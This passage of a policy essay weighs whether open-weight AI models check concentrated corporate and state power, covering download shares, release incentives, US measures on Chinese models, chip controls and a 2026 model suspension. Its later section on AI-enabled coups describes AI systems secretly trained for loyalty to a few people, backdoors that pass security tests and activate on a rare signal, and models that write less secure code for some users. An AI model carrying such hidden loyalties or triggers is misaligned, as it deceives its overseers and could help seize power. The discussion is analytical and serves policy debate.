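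Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of open-model downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion first shifted downloads towards hobbyists and online communities, and Chinese companies' share then grew quickly. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14%. Concentration was rising again, and Longpre and colleagues see this as a possible new consolidation.

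Squaring the download shares of the ten most downloaded developers of open models and adding the results gives a concentration index of about 460, and all other developers could add only about 100. The largest share, 16.4%, belonged to a group that repackages other developers' models for ordinary computers. Crediting those copies to the original developers would raise the index, perhaps by a good deal. Still, two Chinese companies did not simply take over the market when American companies lost open-model downloads.

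The decline of Google and OpenAI in this market is also weak evidence of any loss of power, because neither earns most of its money from open models. OpenAI could lose all its downloads on Hugging Face without losing any ChatGPT customers.

### Chips, clouds and the sites that distribute models

When competition makes models cheaper, profits can move to the companies that supply chips and cloud computing. NTIA notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud market. When Meta made Llama available for commercial use in 2023, Microsoft supported the release, even though this might have reduced the value of its partner OpenAI. A spokesperson said that offering a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the preferred cloud for AI.

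The twenty hosts in the example above could be less independent than they look. If they all rent their machines from three clouds in equal parts, each cloud supplies 10% of the market, and their part of the index is 300 rather than 45. If they all use one company's chips, the market for chips is a monopoly no matter how many hosts there are.

In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models and employs llama.cpp's core team. Nvidia has good reason to keep the site open and popular, because people who download models need chips to run them. But ownership would let Nvidia rank its own models higher, make the default formats work best on its chips, or learn before anyone else which rival models are growing. The index for model developers would not reflect any of this, because the two companies hardly competed in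 selling models. Competition authorities treat such deals as vertical mergers and ask whether the combined company could disadvantage rivals that depend on it.

Users have some protection, because anyone can copy a model's weights to another site if the licence permits it. Alibaba already runs a similar site called ModelScope. But moving two million models and their documentation, and updating the software that downloads them from Hugging Face, would be much harder than copying one model. A regulator could check whether the purchase is causing harm by testing whether models for AMD's or Huawei's chips are as easy to find and run as before, and whether other developers can see the same download data as Nvidia.

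OpenRouter is also being sold. Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy it. Most of the public evidence on open-model use comes from OpenRouter and Hugging Face, so regulators reviewing either deal could ask the new owner to keep publishing the data.

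## Whether developers will keep releasing their best models

Premise 3 requires open weights to keep others near the leader, which they can do only if developers keep publishing new models. Whether developers do so depends largely on what they gain from it.

### Why companies give models away

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up some of the money it could have made by selling access, but it may still gain overall if the release helps another part of its business. According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the model is the product for only a few frontier laboratories, and a cost or a complement for everyone else. Complements are products that people use together, like printers and ink, so when printers get cheaper, people buy more ink. Free models can increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud in the same way, and better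 AI can bring more people to the apps where Meta sells advertising. Free models also make it harder for a rival such as OpenAI to charge high prices.

Suppose publishing a model would halve a developer's sales of access to it but bring in $50 million of other business. A company that sells $20 million of access a year would lose $10 million and gain $50 million, while one that sells $20 billion would lose $10 billion for the same gain.

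In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Meta now offers its strongest models to developers through its own service, so it has more to lose from releasing them openly than it did then.

Companies that are behind have another reason to publish, because few customers would pay for their models. In the Interconnects article *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks most Chinese laboratories, much like OpenAI or Anthropic, aim to build the best model they can. He writes that they began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from companies around San Francisco.

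A shortage of chips can also give developers a reason to release their weights. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot published the weights, companies with more chips could serve the customers it had turned away. Moonshot may also earn money from the larger hosts under K3's licence. Chinese developers can release weights this way only while their government tolerates it.

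Openness may also help with recruiting, since engineers can study a company's work before they apply. But this seems to have mattered less at Meta than the pay and chips it offered researchers in 2025, and the first model from Meta's new laboratory was closed.

Some developers also believe in openness on principle, but it is hard to tell how much this matters while their financial interests favour release too. Cases where release would cost a developer money are more informative, and Meta recently faced one.

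### Meta's record

Meta released the first Llama in 2023, Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and two Llama 4 models in April 2025. It only previewed a third, larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. In a July 2025 essay on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be "careful" about which models it released openly.

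On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) noted that few people could use it outside Meta's own products, which made it even less open than rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, also spoke of plans to open future versions, though in May he reportedly said that Muse Spark itself was unsuitable for open release. The Decoder suggested that Meta changed its approach because its huge spending on AI eventually had to start paying for itself.

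Meta changed direction again on 10 August. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger Muse model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). It also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026).

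Meta kept that promise, but late and with changes. It published the weights on 15 October, 66 days later, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training, because people who run the model themselves do not have the safeguards built into Meta's services.

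The licence also limits who can use the model, according to Riley (2026), *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Most developers can use it for free, but a company that sells hosted access and has more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Meta. The licence forbids use in the military and critical infrastructure, so a foreign army or an electricity grid operator cannot legally use the model to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

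By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). The Muse Wonder models are stronger, and Meta offers them only through its own services, as Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a comparison that excludes all closed and Chinese models. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark where Kimi K3 scored 85, though it beat K3 and the other listed rivals at choosing and using software tools.

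### OpenAI's record

OpenAI stopped publishing its best models much earlier. It released GPT-2 in 2019, then made its models proprietary after Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to PYMNTS. By April 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and its Azure cloud was the only one offering OpenAI's models. Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for exclusive access to models that anyone could download.

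OpenAI did not release the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek had become popular by then, so OpenAI had users to win back. It launched GPT-5 the same month but kept it closed. This let OpenAI offer an open model while continuing to sell a better one, as Meta did in October 2026.

### Do followers publish and leaders withhold?

These records suggest that companies publish their best models while they are behind and stop when they take the lead. In July 2026, Lambert ranked the leading developers by their best public models, which allows a rough test of this. The table follows his order and shows which of these models were open or about to be.

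| Developer | Best public model, mid-July 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | Closed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Max | Closed |

Both leaders withheld their best models, but so did four of the six followers. Being behind is evidently not enough to make a company release its best model openly. Google and Meta already reach billions of people through their own products and have the compute to serve them, while Moonshot and Z.ai have neither advantage. A better rule might be that companies release their best models openly when they cannot sell them well.

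Alibaba seems to fit that rule. It had long sold its largest models only through its cloud, but in July 2026 it announced that it would publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that Alibaba's closed models were not good enough to compete with other closed ones, though he says he has no inside information. Alibaba later kept its newer Qwen4-Max closed.

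Meta's history is harder to explain. The open Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the closed Muse Spark scored 52 when the best models scored 57, according to VentureBeat. Meta therefore closed its models as it approached the leaders, before it had caught up. It still trailed them in July, when it kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed. In October, it openly released a version of that model's successor. Commercial prospects can explain the move to closed models, but the return to open ones might owe as much to Zuckerberg's convictions or to that summer's political debate over open weights.

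An example of a leading developer that published its best model is harder to find. GPT-2 probably comes closest, since it was one of the strongest language models of 2019. But OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so it had no sales to lose.

Xu and colleagues offer a theory of the leader's side of this choice. In their model of a developer that expects a rival, the best strategy depends on how much a customer learns from working with the developer's AI model:

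- If the customer learns little, it will be easy for the rival to win over. The developer discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can.
- If the customer learns more, the developer tries to keep it. It still charges a high fee but discloses less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee to encourage use. It can then disclose more, though not everything, because the customer's experience makes it likely to stay.

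A leader's openness could therefore fall and then rise again as its customers become more attached to its model. The theory gives a plausible reason for a leader to hold something back while it has customers worth keeping. It supports the other half of the pattern less strongly, because the rival in the theory does not choose whether to publish. The theory also counts documents and tools for a closed model as "openness", so greater openness doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can download the weights.

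If companies stop publishing once they can sell their best models, premise 3 has a problem. An open developer that caught up with OpenAI could charge for its model, and would then have a strong reason to keep the next one closed. Open models might stay a few months behind indefinitely, even if their developers could take the lead.

A regulator or board can judge how likely a developer is to keep releasing its best models by asking how much it earns from selling model access, whether it has enough chips to serve the demand itself, and how long it waits before publishing weights. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3, and Meta waited more than nine weeks with Muse Spark 1.2. The anti-monopoly argument would gain support if a developer with many paying customers published its best model in each generation within weeks of starting to sell it. Releases of smaller or older models are much weaker evidence,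 however many there are. Promises of future releases are also much weaker evidence, because a developer can delay a release or change the licence.

### Dean Ball's claim that open weights slow the frontier

A day after Moonshot launched K3, Dean Ball argued on X that open weights would hold back the development of AI. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy and now leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on chips and data centres. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that he later clarified he meant open models would slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities. He thought they spread existing capabilities about as well as closed models do.

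In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that a laboratory has only a few months after releasing a model to earn back its costs before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, after which competition removes the profit. The model earns $6 billion if the lag is six months, but only $2 billion if the lag is two months, which is $1 billion less than it cost. A short lag supports premise 3, but in this example it leaves nobody willing to fund the next closed model.

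The example exaggerates the danger, because customers often stay with a closed model after an open one has matched it. Still, the sums at stake could be large. Wing's *Kimi* (2026), an investor's analysis, estimates that after paying to run their models, closed laboratories keep more than 80% of the revenue from selling access to them, while hosts of open models keep 40% to 45%. In the $250 billion market that Wing expects in 2030, a difference of 35 percentage points would be worth almost $90 billion a year.

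Many people dismissed Ball's argument because he works for OpenAI. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. Ball does have a conflict of interest, but his reasoning deserves an answer regardless. He also praised K3 in the same post, and by early August OpenAI had signed the open letter against restricting open weights.

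Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that progress includes putting AI to use as well as building better models. According to Chizhik, Ball accepted that open models help put AI to use in the short term but kept his long-term view. onusoz (2026) replied sarcastically that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science. Mowshowitz thinks open releases have historically helped others catch up and build on each other's work, but that the loss of profit would probably matter more if every frontier model had to be open.

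The investor Tunguz argues that competition tends to speed up innovation, and mentions that OpenAI has halved its inference costs and that Moonshot has developed a new design for part of its model. These efficiency gains can free up money for research, but they do not show that laboratories would still pay for very large training runs if they expected to lose their lead within weeks.

*Open-source communism*, a blog post, compares model weights to programming languages. Google, Microsoft and Meta can easily afford to give languages away because they earn money from products built around them. That could also work for AI, but those products would have to earn far more to justify a model that costs billions of dollars. Mowshowitz doubts that they would earn enough to cover investment at its current level.

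Lambert agrees with Ball about the effect and welcomes it. He argues that open models leave closed laboratories with less profit to reinvest and lower their valuations, so the laboratories raise less money. He expects this to slow the development of the most transformative systems, giving society more time to solve the problems they bring. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies.

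There is little sign of the slowdown so far, as spending on AI chips and data centres is still rising fast. But it might have risen even faster without open models, and much of the 2026 spending was probably planned before K3 came out. A better test would be whether laboratories cancel or shrink training runs after strong open releases and cite falling margins as the reason in their accounts or investor filings.

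If Ball is right, open models are taking profits from the largest laboratories, which is part of what supporters of the anti-monopoly argument want. Critics of open weights therefore cannot consistently claim both that releases leave the leaders' market power intact and that they destroy the leaders' returns. Supporters also have a problem, because open developers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down.

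### Who would pay for the next model

Companies that sell products used with AI models could pay for some open models even if nobody could make money by selling access. Nvidia, for example, might train an open model to sell more chips. But it would have no reason to spend more than the extra chip sales were worth, and it could favour models that run best on its own hardware.

Governments could also pay. Ball predicts that a world dominated by open weights would probably end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism" and considers a dystopia. He says that while he worked in government, many people lobbied him for a federal data centre costing "eleven or twelve" figures, where startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away. The low end of that range is $10 billion, a fifth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.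 A state could afford that, but it would have to keep paying as training costs rose, and it would gain influence over which models existed.

Existing public programmes are less ambitious than the state-run industry Ball predicts. The European Union's AI Factories give companies access to computing infrastructure, and a Swiss public consortium has released a fully open model. Public funding of this kind does not require the state to run the whole industry.

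Xu and colleagues find that when a government subsidizes customers who use an AI model, in some cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and discloses less, so customers pay more and adapt the model less. A legislator who wants more open models could avoid this problem by paying for training on condition that the developer publishes the weights.

Companies or countries that want an independent model could form a consortium and split the cost. Suppose 20 members each pay $250 million toward a training cost of $5 billion, and the finished model is worth $400 million to each of them. All 20 would benefit from the project. But any one of them could save $250 million by refusing to join and downloading the model when the others publish it. If enough members reasoned this way, nobody would train the model.

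Binding contracts signed before training begins would help, as would giving members a say in which languages and tasks the model handles best. The consortium could also let members use the model for six months before publishing it, but everyone else would then be six months behind.

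## Open weights and the power of states

Countries that share the cost of a model, as in the consortium described above, usually want one that no foreign government can take away from them. The United States and China can both cut off countries that rely on their technology. AI also gives these two states power in their competition with each other, and it gives every government power over its own citizens. Releasing a model's weights can reduce one of these kinds of power and increase another.

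### Why Washington did not ban Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in mid-July 2026 revived ideas that US officials had dropped. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American users without a licence. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had left by the time K3 came out.

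According to the think tank CEPA, the case for a ban rests on the claims that Chinese developers built their models with stolen American technology and that the models threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation and alleged that it had trained K3 on export-controlled Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in the same week the administration defended open weights in general.

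David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, replied that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Most of the best open models are Chinese, so a ban would have left American businesses more dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. A legislator who worries about both corporate and Chinese dominance has to weigh strengthening those two companies against strengthening China.

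Senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times account relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After protests from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. The framework does not restrict open models after release, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the question of Chinese models as far from resolved. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

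Members of Congress have proposed narrower limits. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese developers out of the Defense Department. It would also exclude any model substantially derived from theirs, so an American company that fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen could not sell the result to the Pentagon. Neither proposal would stop a private company from using Qwen for its own work.

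The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes the opposite approach and promotes American open models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and develop policies to encourage adoption. The department would also have to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons with American ones. As Evans describes it, the bill would not ban any model.

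PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, an unofficial tracker, lists the bill at the committee stage. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Chinese state media have already objected. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses Washington of double standards for promoting its own open models while publicising the risks of others.

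The US government's decision not to impose a ban is weak evidence of whether open weights limit anyone's power. Officials had other reasons to hold back, including pressure from large companies and the wish to avoid a quarrel with China before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

### Amodei's argument about chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban because he thinks it would miss the main danger. In a statement on Anthropic's site in late July, he wrote that his greatest fear is an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than America's and using it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argues that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army" and China's security ministry. Forbidding American businesses to download K3 would do nothing to prevent that.

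Amodei would instead keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against smuggling and large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He argues that more capable models need more computing power, and that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips because it cannot make enough of its own.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it benefits from anything that slows Moonshot. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That report is compatible with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, because the restrictions could have been chip controls or action against distillation.

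A published model can counter a secret military one only if it is nearly as good, which is awkward for supporters of open weights because the People's Liberation Army could then download it too.

Amodei's chip controls also have a gap, because they target only authoritarian governments. Someone in Berlin or Brasília might worry about a secret American military model too, and keeping chips out of China would make that model harder to check.

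A recent rule offers a partial test of how much chips matter. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to rent Chinese companies more advanced computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. They thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship model is also late, partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation.

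Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag. Suppose an open model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out, and nobody publishes a better one until its successor arrives. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine and averages six. If they are twelve months apart, it grows to fifteen and averages nine. The real increase should be smaller because other developers would publish models in between, but everyone who relies on Chinese open models would still be somewhat further behind.

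The same rule might do much less to stop a secret military model. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, as the consultant Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A military project would presumably use machines inside China, and the government could take chips from commercial developers if the project ran short. Controls on chips entering China therefore matter more for Amodei's purpose, and US policy on them has been inconsistent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted deliveries of the H200, its main chip approved for China.

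Chinese developers are also trying to do without American chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the performance gap to widen at first, but also expects China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model close to the frontier entirely on Chinese chips, Amodei's argument will be much weaker.

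### Whether wide adoption brings influence

Other Americans think their country's position depends on which models the rest of the world uses. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open models a national priority. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter with a similar argument in July. Its signatories want an American "open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" and do not think one frontier model will decide who leads.

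The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes making an antitrust exemption conditional on open releases. American laboratories want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around the next American release, which they cannot do while releases are occasional and voluntary.

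A model's maker can influence people who download it in several ways. The maker decides what the model will discuss, and Chinese developers have to follow Beijing's content rules. It can design the model to run best on particular chips. It can also hide something in the weights. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. People who have built software around a model will also probably want its successor.

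This influence is still much weaker than a closed provider's power over its customers, and a ministry that runs K3 itself can fine-tune it to change what it will discuss. A maker's influence shrinks as downloading the model gives users more independence, so advocates who promise that American open weights will both free other countries and secure American leadership should explain how much of each they expect.

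High usage of Chinese open models does not prove that China has gained influence. Global Times reports that open models, mainly Chinese ones, handled 54% of the tokens on one American platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, on 25 August. Developers may have chosen them for their price and could switch to other models just as easily. There would be much better evidence of influence if a government softened its policy towards Beijing because its agencies needed the next Qwen model.

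Mark Zuckerberg hopes for both American leadership and the balance of power he described in his 2026 essay. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that the United States and its allies could gain a lasting first-mover advantage from an open ecosystem in which leading companies work closely with their governments.

The two aims are compatible if power is balanced among people and companies and the United States leads other countries. American businesses could then check one another while their country stayed ahead of China. From Brazil's position, however, American leadership also needs a check.

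The aims could also be compatible internationally if the American lead were too short to matter much. But Zuckerberg highly values even a two-month lead, Meta keeps its best models closed, and the licence for Muse Spark Open forbids use by foreign armies.

### The Fable 5 suspension

A country that relies on a foreign AI service can lose it within hours, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Claude Fable 5. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models.

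On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreign users in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider.

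The order hurt American companies as well as foreign ones. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government and called the harm "existential". About 100 cybersecurity leaders complained that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

The order would not have affected a company that ran an open model on its own machines. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and presented the suspension as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose by 33%. But GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5, so a customer who switched would have given up some capability for security of supply.

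The suspension is weaker evidence for open weights than Z.ai suggested, because customers could also have switched to another closed model. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, had the capability that had prompted the order. But in late June the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American organisations. Foreign customers could then not rely on getting the newest models from either company, because one government had power over both.

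### What a country still depends on

A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer withdraws the model, closes the ministry's account or has to obey an order like the one in June. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at chokepoints other than the weights themselves.

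The ministry gets this protection only if it runs the model on machines it controls. If it rents access to K3 from an American cloud company, the US government can order that company to cut off the ministry. The ministry would still be better off than a Fable 5 customer, because it could run the same weights with a host in another country.

Chips are harder to replace. The November rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. A Brazilian ministry that already owns enough chips can keep running K3, but it cannot be sure of replacing them when they fail or buying more when demand grows.

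The ministry also needs updates, because someone has to supply K3 with information about events after its training and correct its flaws. A ministry with good engineers can do some of this itself, but others will depend on a contractor or on the people who maintain open software.

Above all, anyone who downloads a model's weights depends on others for later models. Beijing has not decided how open it wants its developers to be. In a July speech, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for AI that is secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) warns against reading only the call for openness. In autumn 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the draft could also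 restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba has since unveiled its newest flagship model without publishing the weights.

Suppose a country's best available model is four months behind the leader's when the supply of new weights stops. If the length of task that the leader's model can complete doubles every four months, it can at first complete tasks twice as long as the country's model can. A year later, the country is sixteen months behind and the leader's model can complete tasks sixteen times as long. A tax office that uses the country's model to sort letters may hardly notice, but an agency that uses it to defend the power grid against hackers could be in serious trouble.

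Officials can test how much they depend on foreign suppliers by running an important service for a week without foreign accounts, foreign clouds or an internet connection. If the service keeps working, the country is protected against a sudden cutoff, which is what open weights are supposed to provide. But a successful week can give false confidence, because a shortage of chips or newer models takes months to cause trouble. Officials should also work out how long they could manage without new chips or models.

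### Seizing power at home

A government that no longer depends on foreign suppliers may also be harder for its own citizens to restrain. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

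- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People in charge of an AI project could secretly train its systems to serve them. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few people in a laboratory or government could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they could take over.

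Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the paper is about AI systems more capable than people across a broad range of work. The routes to a coup it describes rest on plausible argument rather than observation, and so do any conclusions about how open weights would affect them.

Open weights would help most against exclusive access to AI. If a legislature, the courts and the opposition can run a model about as good as the one a president uses, the president loses much of that advantage. But they need a recent model and enough chips to run it, and a release doesn't remove the advantage of a better model that the president's allies keep private.

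Davidson and colleagues propose sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which does not require publishing the weights. A law could give the legislature and independent auditors access to the best closed model. They would have the leading developer's current system instead of one several months older, and foreign armies could not download it. But a government preparing a coup could cut off the legislature's and auditors' access. Such a government could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, though opposition groups would still need to run them on machines that the police could not seize.

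Open weights would probably make it easier for states to replace people with loyal AI systems. A closed developer can refuse to let a government use its model for repression, and its staff may notice if the government tries. A security service that runs K3 itself can train away the model's refusals without anyone outside knowing.

The size of this effect depends on the country. The US government already has considerable leverage over its suppliers. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government uses of their tools. The Chinese government has even more control over Chinese developers. Open weights matter more to a repressive government that has no AI laboratory and would otherwise need a foreign company's permission. Even that government would need reliable robots or drones before it could replace soldiers, and language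 model weights do not provide them.

Secret loyalties are the hardest case. When weights are public, researchers anywhere can look for suspicious behaviour. An inspector can also check whether an agency has altered its model by comparing its files with the published ones. But a secret loyalty might affect the model's behaviour only after a rare signal, so testers could easily miss it. Armies would probably use private versions that outsiders could not inspect.

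A popular open model could also spread a secret loyalty. If Qwen's makers had hidden one in the original model, for example, some of the many models other developers have built on Qwen might inherit it. For this reason, governments should use AI from several independent providers in critical systems, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Open weights make this cheaper, provided the models are not all built on the same one.

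Open weights also benefit citizens, for example by giving Gladstein's dissident the privacy she needs to plan her protest. But running a model on her laptop will not stop a government that no longer needs human police, so a legislator who supports open weights also needs rules on what the police and army may do with AI. Those rules have to bind the agencies themselves, because an agency that runs its own copy of a model has no supplier that could refuse an illegal order.

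## Whether wider access produces a balance of power or a race

Premise 4 depends on the hope that many holders of advanced AI will check one another. For example, a legislature might use its own AI to monitor a president. The opposing worry is that wider access will create more competitors, who will rush and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

### Zuckerberg's three thought experiments

Mark Zuckerberg uses three thought experiments in Meta's 2026 essay to argue for a balance of power. In each, he imagines that one person or firm has a superintelligent system, and then that everyone does. The first is the lawsuit discussed earlier, in which superintelligent lawyers make the courts fairer only if everyone has one. In the second, one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would be safer than today. In the third,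 a lone business with superintelligence would beat every competitor, but an economy full of such businesses would be more dynamic.

All three examples assume that everyone's AI is equally good and that everyone has the same compute to run it. If compute is unequal, the tenant could face a landlord who runs a thousand copies. The examples also assume that people are safe once they can match their opponents, which is true only in some contests.

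The business example is the most convincing. A bakery can survive without beating the chain across the street, as long as it keeps enough customers to cover its costs, and customers gain from the competition. The bakery's AI could even be six months older than the chain's, if both are good enough to plan orders and write advertisements. The example is less convincing in markets where a small lead wins most of the customers.

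In court, equal access to AI helps when the case depends on a legal point that both lawyers can find, but it helps less when the richer side wins by wearing the other down. A blog post replying to Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, warns that AI could produce endless motions and demands for documents, so that giving it to both sides "raises the cost of the fight without changing who wins it". Judges could cap the number of filings, but then the balance would come partly from court rules rather than from wider access to AI.

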